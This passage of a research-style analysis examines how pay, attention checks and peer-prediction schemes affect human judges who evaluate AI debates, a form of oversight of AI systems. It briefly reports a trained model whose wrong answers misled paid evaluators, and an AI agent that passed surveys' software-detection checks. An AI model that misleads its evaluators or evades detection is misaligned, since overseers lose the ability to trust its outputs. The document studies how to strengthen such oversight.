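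The gate in the detective study meets this condition, because Liu and colleagues assigned debates in the order in which people passed it. The speed filter and the content question don't, but they removed so few people that we can bound the bias they might have introduced. The plan called for 160 judges in debates where the first speaker used the manipulative style and 160 where the second speaker did, and the filters removed 12 and 11 of them, respectively. If all 23 had voted against the manipulative side, the shift would fall from 8.6 points to 4.4. If they had voted at random, it would be about 8.0. The exclusions can't have produced the result by themselves, though the worst case would leave it much less certain. Another 48 people returned the task or ran out of time. Any who left at the gate can't have biased the result, but those who gave up halfway through a debate could have.

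The exclusions in Carro and colleagues' study were much larger, with about 690 people recruited and 507 kept, or 26.5% dropped. The researchers removed participants who failed a question on an uncontroversial point from the debate or finished very quickly, along with some chosen at random to balance the judges' starting beliefs. Let *d* be the share dropped, *k* the accuracy of those kept, and *x* the accuracy that the dropped judges would have had. Then the accuracy of everyone recruited is

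$$(1-d)\,k + d\,x$$

The 92 judges kept in the plain debate condition were right 57.6% of the time after the debate. The exclusion rate covers all five conditions together, so applying it to this one is an assumption. If the dropped judges would have guessed, the result is 0.735 × 57.6% + 0.265 × 50%, or about 55.6%. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Accuracy of the dropped judges | Accuracy of everyone recruited |
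|---|---|
| 0% | 42.3% |
| 41.3%, the kept judges' score before the debate | 53.3% |
| 50% | 55.6% |
| 57.6%, the same as the kept judges | 57.6% |
| 100% | 68.8% |

The extremes are unrealistic, but they are the only limits that hold without assuming anything about the missing people. The 41.3% row is worth taking seriously, because a judge who skipped the debate would have no reason to change her first answer. If so, the gain from debate shrinks from 16.3 points to 12.0. The random removals would make this drop smaller, since people removed at random would have scored about as well as those who stayed. If consultancy lost the same share of judges and they too would have guessed, debate's lead over consultancy falls from 8.9 points to 6.5.

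The 57.6% is an estimate for people who pass the checks, so it suits a laboratory that would apply the same checks and use only those people's verdicts. That laboratory would have to recruit about 136 people for every 100 usable verdicts. The lower figures are closer to what a laboratory would get by hiring from the same platform and using everyone's verdicts.

### Participants who answer with a language model

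Most checks are designed to catch carelessness that shows up as haste or wrong answers, but a participant who hands the task to a language model may show neither. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in online surveys. It passed nearly all the standard attention checks, as well as questions designed to detect software. The experiment did not measure how many participants use such agents.

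Every text-based check is weaker when a debate judge can use a language model. A model easily follows an instructed-response item and, given the transcript, can answer a content question more reliably than a tired person. It can explain the study's goal in the entry screening, and an agent can wait out a countdown. Screening by agreement and explanations might even favour judges who use a model, because two people who consult the same one will tend to give the same verdict, and both will submit clear and fluent reasons.

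If judges consult a chatbot, the effect on measured accuracy depends on what the chatbot knows. In the study by Carro and colleagues, five commercial models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly without any debate, so asking a chatbot would help a participant more than reading the debate. The human judges' first answers were right only 48.5% of the time on average, so few of them can have been cheating at that stage. Some might have turned to a chatbot later, when they had a transcript to read. If the chatbot was right 85% of the time and the other judges' accuracy stayed at 41.3%, about 37% of the judges in the plain debate condition would have had to do this to produce the entire gain in accuracy. That seems unlikely, especially since the consultancy judges didn't improve, but a smaller number could have inflated the gain.

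Cheating would instead have lowered accuracy in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where neither the judge nor a chatbot could see the story containing the evidence. GPT-4-Turbo did worse than people under every protocol. If a fifth of the judges had copied its verdicts, accuracy would have fallen from 88% to 85.6% in debate and from 78% to 73.2% in consultancy. The measured advantage of debate would have grown from 10 points to 12.4, only because the model is much less accurate at judging consultancy than debate. Newer models may be better judges, which would change these figures.

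Researchers can make it harder for judges to cheat with a chatbot by disabling copy and paste, though this won't stop someone with a phone camera or an agent that reads the screen. They can also make cheating less useful by hiding the evidence from the judge, so that the chatbot's general knowledge doesn't help and it has to work from the same transcript. The most direct test would be to have a second group judge the same debates in a supervised room. If the online group's verdicts looked more like a language model's than the supervised group's did, researchers would have good reason to distrust the online verdicts, even if everyone had passed the checks.

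## Does incentive pay make judges work harder or judge better?

A bonus improves verdicts only if it makes judges work harder and the extra effort makes them more accurate. A direct test would randomly assign judges to different pay for judging the same debates and record their effort and accuracy. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Liu and colleagues offered every judge the same terms. Carro and colleagues paid some groups more than others, but most of those groups also did different tasks.

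Comparing accuracy across published studies can't isolate the effect of pay, because the studies also differ in their judges, stories and formats. Even if the best-paid judges were the most accurate, the higher fee might just have attracted better readers.

Researchers have run randomised experiments on pay for other tasks, though. Several measured both how long people worked and how often they were right, and pay often affects the two differently.

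### Bonuses in online piecework

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words, roughly the length of a short debate transcript. Each article contained 20 planted typos. Workers accepted the task for $0.50 before they heard about any bonus, so the bonus couldn't affect who took part. Some never heard of a bonus, some got an extra $1 whatever they did, and some got the extra $1 only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers had found.

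Workers in each bonus group found an average of 1.3 more typos than those with no bonus, though the evidence is modest (p is about 0.04 for each group in one-sided tests). Including the base payment, the conditional bonus cost $0.97 per worker, because only about 47% earned it, compared with $1.50 for paying everyone the extra dollar.

The researchers also promised half the workers their base payment if they found just one typo. Among workers with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer typos on average. Workers without the promise had apparently been working partly to avoid having their work rejected, and this fear improved quality about as much as a dollar bonus did. Crowd judges probably feel some of the same pressure.

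The break-even calculation for a debate judge left out her flat payment because she would get it either way. Ho and colleagues propose a model that keeps it in. A worker chooses the quality of work *q* that maximises

$$U(q) = F\,\Pr(\text{fee}\mid q) + B\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

where *F* is the fixed fee, *B* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is what the effort costs her. Both probabilities are her own guesses. If she thinks the researchers might reject careless work, a larger fee gives her more to lose, so even an unconditional raise can make her more careful.

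This may explain a disagreement with earlier experiments. Mason and Watts, for example, found that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not better ones. They suggested that workers base their idea of fair pay on the fee they are offered, so better-paid workers don't feel more generously paid. Ho and colleagues point out that the earlier tasks were either easy or came with instructions that may have told workers what counted as acceptable. Workers would then have had little fear of rejection, so a larger fee would have given them little extra reason to do better work.

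The size of a bonus matters up to a point. In another proofreading experiment, adding a five-cent bonus to the $0.50 fee had no visible effect, while bonuses of 50 cents and $1 improved the work, with diminishing returns. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen social and financial schemes for a task analysing online content. Four of the schemes tied pay to performance, but the bonus was only 3 cents on a 30-cent fee, and the schemes made little difference to quality. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that varying the bonus changed neither quality nor effort. Its bonuses ran from 4 to 32 cents on a one-cent fee, so even the smallest may have been enough to get workers' best efforts.

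Liu and colleagues paid a bonus of fifty cents for a correct verdict. That was 11% of the base fee, close to the proportion that had little effect in the proofreading and rating experiments. Workers may respond to the absolute amount instead, but fifty cents was small by that measure too.

The wording of the target also mattered. Ho and colleagues offered some workers a $1 bonus for finding five typos and others the same bonus for finding 25% of what other workers had found. The article had 20 typos, so the two targets were nearly identical, yet workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more typos. They didn't know how many typos there were and may have aimed high to be safe. A target of 100% did no better than no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up. A lab that pays judges for getting, for example, eight out of ten verdicts right would also have to choose how to word the target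 and how high to set it.

### The task has to respond to effort

Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks. For each, they checked whether workers on the flat fee did better work when they spent longer, and whether a $1 bonus improved the work.

| Task | Workers | Time and quality at flat pay | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 1,000 | 0.42 more typos per extra minute | 1.3 more typos found |
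| Spotting differences between pictures | 800 invited | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | More correct answers than under any other scheme |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No significant relation | No significant effect |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | No significant relation | No significant effect |

A task is effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. A bonus improved work on the two tasks that seemed effort-responsive, but not on the other two, which involved handwriting and accented speech. Workers on the flat fee already got 95.2% of words right with handwriting, so there was little to improve. They got only 75.4% right with accented speech, but listening harder doesn't help someone who can't make out a word.

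Ho and colleagues suggest that anyone considering a bonus should first run a small pilot at flat pay and plot work quality against time spent. The plot is only a rough guide, because slow workers may be conscientious people who would do well at any speed. Quality would then rise with time even if the extra time didn't improve anyone's work. In a debate, quality could also fall with time, because confused judges may reread the transcript and still choose the wrong answer.

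In its review of earlier research, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites Yin and Chen's finding that very engaged and very unengaged workers seemed indifferent to bonuses, while bonuses improved the work of those in between. Judges who pass strict screening may already be trying hard, so a bonus could matter less to them than to an unscreened crowd.

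### Higher stakes in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments on a wider range of tasks show similar results. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies comparing different levels of performance pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay improved performance mainly in judgment tasks where it made people work harder and the extra effort helped. Camerer and Hogarth didn't sample the studies systematically, and they ask readers to treat their conclusions as informed conjecture.

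Some of these studies measured time and accuracy separately. In one, by Libby and Lipe, people studied 28 checks that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Those paid 10 cents per correct item, with a $5 prize for the top scorers, worked about three minutes longer than those paid a flat $2, and recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8. When people only had to recognise the items on a list, the same kind of bonus raised the score only from 15.8 to 16.3.

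The effect of a bonus also depends on ability. In a study by Awasthi and Pratt, paying $2.42 for each correct answer raised the average time from 4.2 to 5.7 minutes, but the share of people making errors fell only from 46% to 41%. Among people who scored high on a psychological test of perceptual skill, that share fell from 44% to 21%. Camerer and Hogarth call such skills "cognitive capital" and argue that people build them over days or years, too slowly for a bonus to create them during a session.

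Incentives can also make people's judgments less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honours, and gave some of them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. People with no incentive mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents per correct prediction tended to trust their own judgment over the formula, and got 63% right. Many debate experiments give judges a similar rule, to trust only quotations that software has verified. Judges who badly want a bonus might rely on their own judgment instead.

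A bonus can also backfire if it is too small. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which college students answered fifty questions from IQ tests. The students did better with a large enough bonus for correct answers, but worse with a very small one than with none. One explanation is that a very small payment weakens people's own wish to do well, though psychologists disagree about this.

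*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) had the largest stakes. It tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi on problems that people commonly get wrong. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus. The researchers then offered a bonus for a correct answer on a different kind of problem. The bonus was $1.30 in some sessions, chosen at random, and $130 in the others, which was more than the typical student's monthly income.

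The students took no longer with a $1.30 bonus than with none, but about 40% longer with a $130 bonus. In five of the six tasks, however, their error rate was statistically indistinguishable between the two bonuses, and it stayed between 40% and 90% even with the larger one. The researchers can rule out improvements larger than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Sixty-eight economists and students had predicted that performance would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

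The exception was a short test of questions with a tempting wrong answer, where scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small gain. In one question, a bat and a ball together cost 110 shillings, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5, and a little extra thought is enough to catch this kind of mistake.

Students did much worse on a puzzle in which they had to say which of four cards they would turn over to test a claim such as "all cards with an even number on one side are green on the other". Across all levels of pay, 14% got it right, compared with 57% when the same puzzle was about checking the ages of people drinking in a bar. Putting the problem in familiar terms therefore helped far more than multiplying the bonus by a hundred, which had no reliable effect. If debate judges are like these students, a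 debater who explains a difficult point well may improve accuracy more than any realistic bonus.

### Paying people to check an AI system's advice

Judging a debate also involves deciding when to trust an AI system. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested how pay affects this decision in a simpler setting. They showed 180 people on Prolific up to 30 distorted photographs, each with an AI system's guess at what it contained and the system's confidence in that guess. Participants could accept the guess or classify the picture themselves. They had five minutes in total, so time spent classifying one picture left less for the others.

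The researchers expected people to accept too many guesses even if they were perfectly rational. In their model, a person accepts the guess if

$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

where the two probabilities are the AI system's and the person's chances of being right, λ is the cost of solving the picture, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. This is the same comparison as the break-even rule for a debate judge. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving a picture takes effort worth one penny. A person then does better to accept the guess unless her own answer would be at least 17 points more likely to be right.

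To offset this, Holstein and colleagues moved some of the pay into a bonus for solving pictures correctly without accepting the guess. They randomly assigned 60 people to each of three schemes, all with the same maximum payout.

| Payment | Pictures completed | Accepted the AI's guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 25.4 | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any picture correctly | 26.9 | 13.0% | 63.2% |
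| 3p, plus 6p for solving pictures where the AI was unsure | 23.6 | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly changed what people did but barely changed how often they were right. Holstein and colleagues report the small differences in accuracy as highly significant, which is hard to believe given their effect sizes. The first and second schemes differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test would give a *t* statistic of about 0.5, but they report 6.0. Their test weighted participants by how precisely each one's performance was measured, and it probably treated those weights as extra observations. The drop in accepted guesses is large enough to be significant under any reasonable test.

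The bonus for solving every picture also encouraged people to choose to solve pictures without making a real effort. Participants on this scheme often chose to solve a picture and then gave the AI system's answer. Some of these answers surely matched because the participant and the AI system were both right, but several participants wrote that they had chosen to solve and then given the system's answer for the bonus. A laboratory that paid debate judges for each question they asked, or each extra round they requested, could expect the same behaviour.

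### Which parts of judging respond to effort

Checking quotations is the part of debate judging most like proofreading. The judge has to notice when a verified quotation doesn't support the claim beside it, and a careful second look should catch more of these mismatches. Pay therefore has a good chance of helping here, but it may not help much. Perfect attention would have added only about three points of accuracy in debate in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. The same calculation gives a possible gain of about six points in the human debates of Michael and colleagues. Both teams selected or trained their judges, so ordinary crowd judges may have more room to improve.

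Asking good questions depends more on skill. A judge has to work out what a dishonest debater is avoiding, and she can't do that just by wanting the bonus. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who couldn't. If skill is the problem, a laboratory would do better to spend its money on practice, or on finding judges who are already good at questioning.

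Pay could easily change how often judges request another round, because it takes only one click. In the leaderboard study, extra rounds helped judges when the debaters were people but hardly at all when they were AI systems. The larger reward for correct verdicts that Michael and colleagues suggest would therefore make more sense in the human debates.

In an experiment by Stone and Ziebart, which Holstein and colleagues describe, people whose pay depended on their performance took longer, examined more information and chose more accurately than people who received rewards at random. This gives some reason for optimism about decisions of this kind.

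Bonuses probably help judges least at seeing through rhetoric. Wen and colleagues hired evaluators to check answers about stories and doubled their pay for a correct verdict, but the evaluators still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. The Nairobi experiment suggests that a bonus might help a judge correct a first impression if a moment's thought exposes the flaw. It is unlikely to help a judge who has thought about a misleading argument at length and finds it convincing.

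Changing what the bonus rewards might counter bias. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that a bonus based on comparing workers' answers with one another corrected biases shared by many workers, which a majority vote can't do.

### How many judges a test would need

A single verdict is either right or wrong, so it carries little information, and experiments on accuracy need a lot of judges. Suppose flat-paid judges are right 60% of the time and a bonus raises this to 65%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that would give a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of judges they need in each group, if each judges one debate, is

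$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.60\times0.40 + 0.65\times0.35}{(0.65-0.60)^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

That is 2,940 judges, about eight times the 369 whom Liu and colleagues analysed. If they had split those 369 evenly between two levels of pay, the smallest difference they could have detected with 80% probability would have been about 14 points.

Effort is easier to study because pay should affect it more strongly, and the formula from the first section shows by how much. If the debates are good enough that attentive judges are right 90% of the time, and inattentive judges guess, then 60% accuracy means that a quarter of verdicts follow an attentive reading. The table assumes that researchers can tell perfectly who read attentively.

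| Accuracy rises from 60% to | Attentive verdicts rise from 25% to | Judges per group to detect the change in accuracy | Judges per group to detect the change in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 30% | 9,330 | 1,250 |
| 65% | 37.5% | 1,470 | 210 |
| 70% | 50% | 350 | 55 |

An experiment with 210 judges in each group would probably detect the rise in attention in the middle row, but it would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the five-point gain in accuracy. The paper might then report that the bonus made judges work harder but not judge better, even though it did both. Low statistical power could also explain some of the null results in other fields. In the Nairobi experiment, the more precise estimates leave room for a gain of only about three points, but the least precise leave room for a gain of 18.

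Researchers can recruit fewer people if each person judges several debates, but verdicts from the same judge tend to be similar. With ten debates per judge and a correlation of 0.1 between one judge's verdicts, they would need about 280 judges and 2,800 verdicts in each group. Each judge should stay at one level of pay throughout. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that workers did better when their bonus rose from one task to the next and worse when it fell, although the size of the bonus alone made no difference. Switching judges between high and low pay would measure their reaction to the change instead of the effect of the pay.

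### An experiment that would settle it

A laboratory could first run a cheaper test of whether effort improves verdicts at all. It could pay everyone the same and randomly assign half the judges to read under supervision and answer a question after each speech. If that raised the share of attentive verdicts from 25% to 75%, accuracy in the example above would rise from 60% to 80%, and about 80 judges in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If accuracy didn't improve, a bonus for reading more carefully would be very unlikely to help, and the laboratory could work on the debates instead.

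If accuracy did improve, the next experiment would vary the pay. Judges in every group would read the same finished transcripts, and the story would stay hidden to limit what they could gain by consulting a chatbot. The laboratory would advertise a single fee and tell judges about any bonus only after they accepted, so that the bonus did not affect who took part. Ho and colleagues addressed the same problem by paying people five cents to join a contact list, assigning them to groups at random, and then inviting each group to its own version of the task.

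The experiment needs at least four groups. One would get the $4.50 flat fee that Liu and colleagues used, and another would get the same fee plus their fifty-cent bonus. A third would get the fee plus a $10 bonus, which is above the $6 in the earlier break-even example. The fourth would get a flat $11, about what the third group would earn on average if its judges were right 65% of the time. Without this group, researchers couldn't tell whether judges were responding to the condition attached to the bonus or to being paid more. All four groups would need the same written rule about when the researchers would reject their work.

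Comparing each of the other three groups with the basic flat-fee group raises the risk of a false positive, and correcting for this means recruiting about 1,960 judges per group. Paying all four groups would cost roughly $61,000 before platform fees. A simpler study with only the basic fee and the $10 bonus would need 1,470 judges per group and cost about $23,000.

The laboratory should measure effort in several ways, because any single measure can mislead. It could time how long the judge spends on each speech, counting only while her window is active, ask about a detail in the last rebuttal after the verdict, and have her mark the quotation that decided her verdict. It could offer an optional extra round that pays nothing, to see who reads it. None of these should earn a bonus, or judges will do them for the money. The main analysis should include every judge who learned her pay, since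 a bonus could affect who finishes the task and who passes the checks.

With 1,470 judges in each group, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 3.5 points either way. If judges with the $10 bonus read for longer and answered more of the detail questions correctly, but their accuracy was within a point of the flat-paid group's, the laboratory could rule out a gain of more than about five points and would have little reason to pay such bonuses.

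Testing whether pay changes the measured advantage of debate over consultancy would take more judges. A bonus might help consultancy judges more than debate judges, for instance because they have more room to improve, and the measured advantage would then depend on how much the researchers paid. To detect a five-point change in that advantage, researchers would need about 2,940 judges for each combination of protocol and pay, or nearly 12,000 in all.

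## Paying judges when nobody knows the right answer

Accuracy bonuses and scoring rules require a known answer, and a laboratory using debate to check a stronger AI system often won't have one. The laboratory can still tie pay to something that usually matches the truth, such as an expert's opinion or the verdicts of other judges.

### Hidden questions with known answers

A laboratory can mix debates with known answers in among the real ones and pay a bonus only for correct verdicts on the debates with known answers. If a share *g* of the debates are these hidden tests and each correct test verdict pays *b*/*g*, a judge who can't tell which debates are tests expects to earn *b* for a correct verdict on any debate. With one test in every ten debates, paying $5 for each correct test verdict gives her the same incentive as paying 50 cents for a correct verdict on every debate.

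The incentive shrinks if she can spot the tests. If she recognises half of them, only about 5% of the debates that look ordinary to her are tests, so a correct verdict on an ordinary-looking debate is worth 26 cents to her instead of 50. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, raise a similar worry that students who grade each other's work in online courses may take care over the pre-graded assignments that qualify them as graders, then relax.

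The tests must also resemble the real debates. A laboratory mostly has answers to questions that people can already settle, or to questions where it has hidden the evidence from the judge, as in the QuALITY experiments. A judge could become good at disputes about short stories without improving at disputes about unfamiliar research.

### Audits by experts

In an audit, the laboratory waits until the judge has given her verdicts, then picks a random share *q* of the real debates for an expert to decide. The judge can't tell in advance which debates will be audited. She receives *b*/*q* for each audited verdict that matches the expert's, so a correct verdict earns her *q* × *b*/*q* = *b* on average.

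Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, work out the lowest audit rate that makes careful work worthwhile whatever the other judges do. In the notation of the earlier break-even rule, with *c* for the cost of reading carefully and *B* for the prize on an audited debate, it is

$$q = \frac{c}{B \times \Delta p}$$

The judge in the earlier example needed a $6 bonus to read for two more minutes. A $6 prize works only if experts audit every debate, while a $60 prize needs audits of 10% of debates and a $600 prize needs 1%. If she is right 65% of the time, her bonuses average $3.90 a debate in all three cases, so rarer audits save expert time without costing the laboratory more in bonuses. If an expert charges $200 a debate, cutting the audit rate from 10% to 1% reduces the average cost of audits from $20 to $2 a debate.

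If prizes are large and rare, a judge who doesn't value $600 a hundred times as much as $6 needs a bigger prize than the formula gives, and she has to trust the laboratory to run the audits. The formula shows that the number of checks needed depends on the largest prize the laboratory will pay, though Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. Heavy fines for failing an audit would also reduce the number of checks, but *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers usually can't make workers pay them.

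Experts also make mistakes. If the expert is right with probability *a*, and her errors are unrelated to the judge's, each extra percentage point of judge accuracy raises the chance that their verdicts match by only 2*a* − 1 points. If she is right 90% of the time, the bonus has to be 25% larger to give the same incentive as with an expert who is always right. If the same lie fools both of them, the judge gets the bonus for a wrong verdict.

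### Payment on later outcomes

The right answer to some questions becomes known later, for example when a program crashes in use or another team repeats an experiment and gets a different result. If a share *r* of the questions resolve this way, the laboratory can promise *b*/*r* instead of *b* for each correct verdict on those. The judge may value this bonus less because she has to wait for it. If half the questions resolve, and she values a dollar in six months at 80 cents today, a bonus paid in six months must be $6 / (0.5 × 0.8) = $15 to match the incentive of an immediate $6 bonus.

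The verdict can also determine whether anyone sees the outcome. If a judge rejects an AI system's plan and the laboratory drops it, nobody learns whether it would have worked. A judge who can earn a bonus only on plans that go ahead has a reason to approve them. For the most serious questions, the outcome that would prove a verdict wrong may be the harm the laboratory hired judges to prevent.

### Agreement bonuses

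The cheapest substitute for the right answer is another judge's verdict. An agreement bonus pays *b* if the judge's verdict matches that of another judge picked at random. The other judge acts as a fallible auditor, so the formula for fallible experts applies, with *a* now the share of other judges who are right. If they are right 88% of the time, as in the debates run by Khan and colleagues, an extra point of accuracy raises a judge's expected bonus by 76% of what it would under an accuracy bonus of the same size. This assumes that judges make their mistakes independently.

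When most judges make the same mistake, a bonus for agreeing with another judge pays less for the right answer than for the wrong one. In the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues, 59% of judges chose the wrong side when it spoke first. Suppose that the speaking order caused this, and that a careful judge in such a debate has identified the real culprit. If the bonus is *b*, she expects 0.59*b* if she joins the others and 0.41*b* if she gives the right answer. With a fifty-cent bonus, she expects to earn nine cents less by answering correctly.

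Careful reading also earns less on average than picking the first speaker. When the true side spoke first, 63% of judges chose it. If each side speaks first half the time, a judge who is always right matches a random peer in 52% of debates, while a judge who picks the first speaker without reading anything matches in 61%. The more judges do this, the more often it earns the bonus. If they all do it, they all collect the full bonus and their verdicts carry no information about which side is right. Replacing the random peer with the majority of three other judges strengthens the incentive to pick the first speaker. When the true side speaks second, that choice then pays 0.63*b* on average and being right pays 0.37*b*.

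### One study with both kinds of payment

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had judges answer one question with a true answer and one without. They studied political hostility between people, and no AI systems debated. They analysed 203 participants from a university's courses and volunteer pool, of whom 151 debated an issue such as abortion rights in an anonymous chat and 52 wrote essays. Each debate paired two people who privately held the same view, and one of them had to pretend to hold the opposite view. Participants then judged one or two exchanges between other pairs, and each exchange had at least three judges. They had to say who was pretending, which was the question with a true answer, and who had made the best argument.

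The researchers knew who was pretending because they had assigned the roles, but they had no independent way to tell which argument was best. So they treated the judges' majority choice as correct and paid each judge who agreed with it. They chose this rule because it was simple to run and to explain.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how judges were paid for the other question, which was to spot the pretender. In the section on judging, they were paid for identifying the pretender correctly, but in the section on pay, they received a $3 bonus when their choice matched the majority's. If the second account is right, the researchers paid for agreement even where they knew the truth. The paper also gives the judging bonus as 25% of the possible bonuses, although $3 is 11% of the stated maximum of $27.

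A majority vote is a reasonable standard if "best" means most persuasive to this audience. But 122 of the 203 participants called themselves liberal, so a judge who wanted the bonus could have backed the liberal side on abortion without weighing the arguments. The bonus may also have been easy to win by luck. If three judges vote at random and each judge's own vote counts toward the majority, each has a three in four chance of agreeing with it.

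Every judge was paid under the same scheme, so the experiment can't show how the pay affected their verdicts. The pretender question would suit a direct test. Researchers could pay half the judges for matching the true answer and half for matching the majority's answer, then compare the two groups' accuracy.

### Peer prediction

Peer-prediction schemes also compare judges with one another, but they are designed to reward information rather than agreement. In the original version (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), researchers use one judge's verdict to forecast another's, then pay the first judge according to how well the forecast matches the second judge's actual verdict, as measured by a proper scoring rule. To make the forecast, they must know beforehand how judges' verdicts relate to one another. Dasgupta and Ghosh add that the scheme treats a judge's ability as fixed, when in practice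 it depends on how hard she works.

The detective study shows how weak the incentive can be. If we take its accuracies at face value, the chance that a random peer chose the second speaker is 39.1% when the judge also chose the second speaker and 38.9% when the judge chose the first. Because these chances are nearly equal, judges earn almost nothing extra for an honest verdict.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks each judge for a verdict and for a prediction of how the other judges will vote. It rewards verdicts that turn out to be more common than people predicted, with the score

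$$\log_2 \frac{\text{actual share of judges giving that verdict}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

where the predicted share is a geometric average of the judges' predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If judges know about the bias and expect 61% to choose the first speaker, a wrong side that speaks first does slightly worse than expected, with 59%. The true side does slightly better, with 41% against an expected 39%, so a correct verdict scores higher. If judges don't know about the bias and expect an even split, the scheme rewards the wrong verdict. As Dasgupta and Ghosh note, its guarantee also needs the number of judges on each question to grow without limit, which would be costly for debates.

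Two other schemes don't ask for predictions. One by Faltings and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe, divides the agreement bonus by how common the verdict is overall. Dasgupta and Ghosh use subtraction instead:

$$\text{pay} = b \times (\text{agreement on this debate} - \text{agreement expected anyway})$$

A judge's bonus can depend on whether they agree with a randomly chosen peer, minus the probability that the two would agree by chance. The first term is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Researchers estimate the second from the verdicts the two gave on other debates. If everyone always names the first speaker, both terms are 1 and nobody earns a bonus.

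The table gives the judge's expected pay, as a multiple of *b*, in a debate where the wrong side spoke first. For the subtraction scheme, the figure includes the effect of her verdict on the second term in her other debates.

| Scheme | Joins the first speaker's side (wrong) | Names the real culprit (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy bonus | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement with a random judge | 0.59 | 0.41 |
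| Agreement divided by how common the verdict is | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Agreement minus expected agreement | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Truth serum, judges expect 61% for the first speaker | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Truth serum, judges expect 50% | 0.24 | −0.29 |

In the third and fourth rows, the judge earns more by being right only because the researchers record each verdict as "first speaker" or "second speaker". Suppose they record it as answer A or answer B instead, with each answer going first half the time. The overall shares are then even, which hides the speaking-order bias, and the subtraction scheme pays 0.09*b* for the wrong verdict and −0.09*b* for the right one. Researchers can correct for speaking order because they know about it, but they can't correct for a bias they haven't noticed.

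The schemes also work only if judges' verdicts are positively correlated with the truth. If judges had been right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first but only 35% when it spoke second, the subtraction scheme would have paid more for wrong verdicts, even with the better record-keeping. When the correlation is weak, the payments have to be large. In the detective study, going from a guess to certainty would raise a judge's expected pay by only 0.02*b*, compared with 0.5*b* under an accuracy bonus, so *b* would have to be 25 times as large to give the same incentive.

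### Shared shortcuts

Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness extends to every scheme that uses only the judges' reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports relate to the truth. In some situations, every judge would be better off if they all based their verdicts on the same easily seen feature of the debate, such as which side wrote more or sounded more confident. Their verdicts would agree perfectly and vary from debate to debate, just as the verdicts of perfect judges would. Under the subtraction scheme, with each answer true half the time, judges who all follow such a cue earn 0.5*b* a debate. Careful judges who are right 88% of the time earn 0.29*b*, and they have to do the reading.

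In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, careful, honest judging is essentially the only stable outcome if each debate has some chance, however small, of including a trusted judge who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. But the model doesn't include an easy cue that everyone can see. It is also unclear whether strangers on a platform would settle on the same shortcut without talking to each other. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental results as mixed, with people reporting honestly in several experiments and colluding on uninformative answers in one.

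Gao and colleagues recommend paying judges for correct verdicts on audited debates and a fixed sum on all others. Adding an agreement bonus to the unaudited debates can increase the number of audits needed. Suppose careful reading costs a judge $1.13 and raises her accuracy from 50% to 90%, and an audited correct verdict pays $10. With fixed pay on unaudited debates, careful reading is worthwhile if experts audit at least 28% of debates. If unaudited debates instead carry a $1 agreement bonus and all the other judges follow a meaningless cue, a judge who reads carefully loses half of that bonus on average, so the audit rate has to rise to 36%. Gao and colleagues also ran a peer-grading system of the simpler kind, without an agreement bonus, for three years in a large class and report that it worked well.

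Xu and colleagues dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They assume that workers honestly report what they see, and ask how much money it takes to keep each worker at a given level of effort when the others are already working that hard. In their example, two workers compete for a single prize, which has to grow as the scores become noisier. If the scoring adds three times as much variance as there is in the quality of the work, the prize must double. They cite a result by Zhang and Schoenebeck that peer prediction is about as sensitive to effort as checking 20% of tasks, provided workers already try reasonably hard.

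The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues study what it takes to get a crowd to stop using a shared shortcut, and Xu and colleagues to keep a hard-working crowd working hard. Peer prediction therefore suits screened judges with a record of careful work better than new recruits, and a laboratory could use a few audits to find out which kind of judges it has.

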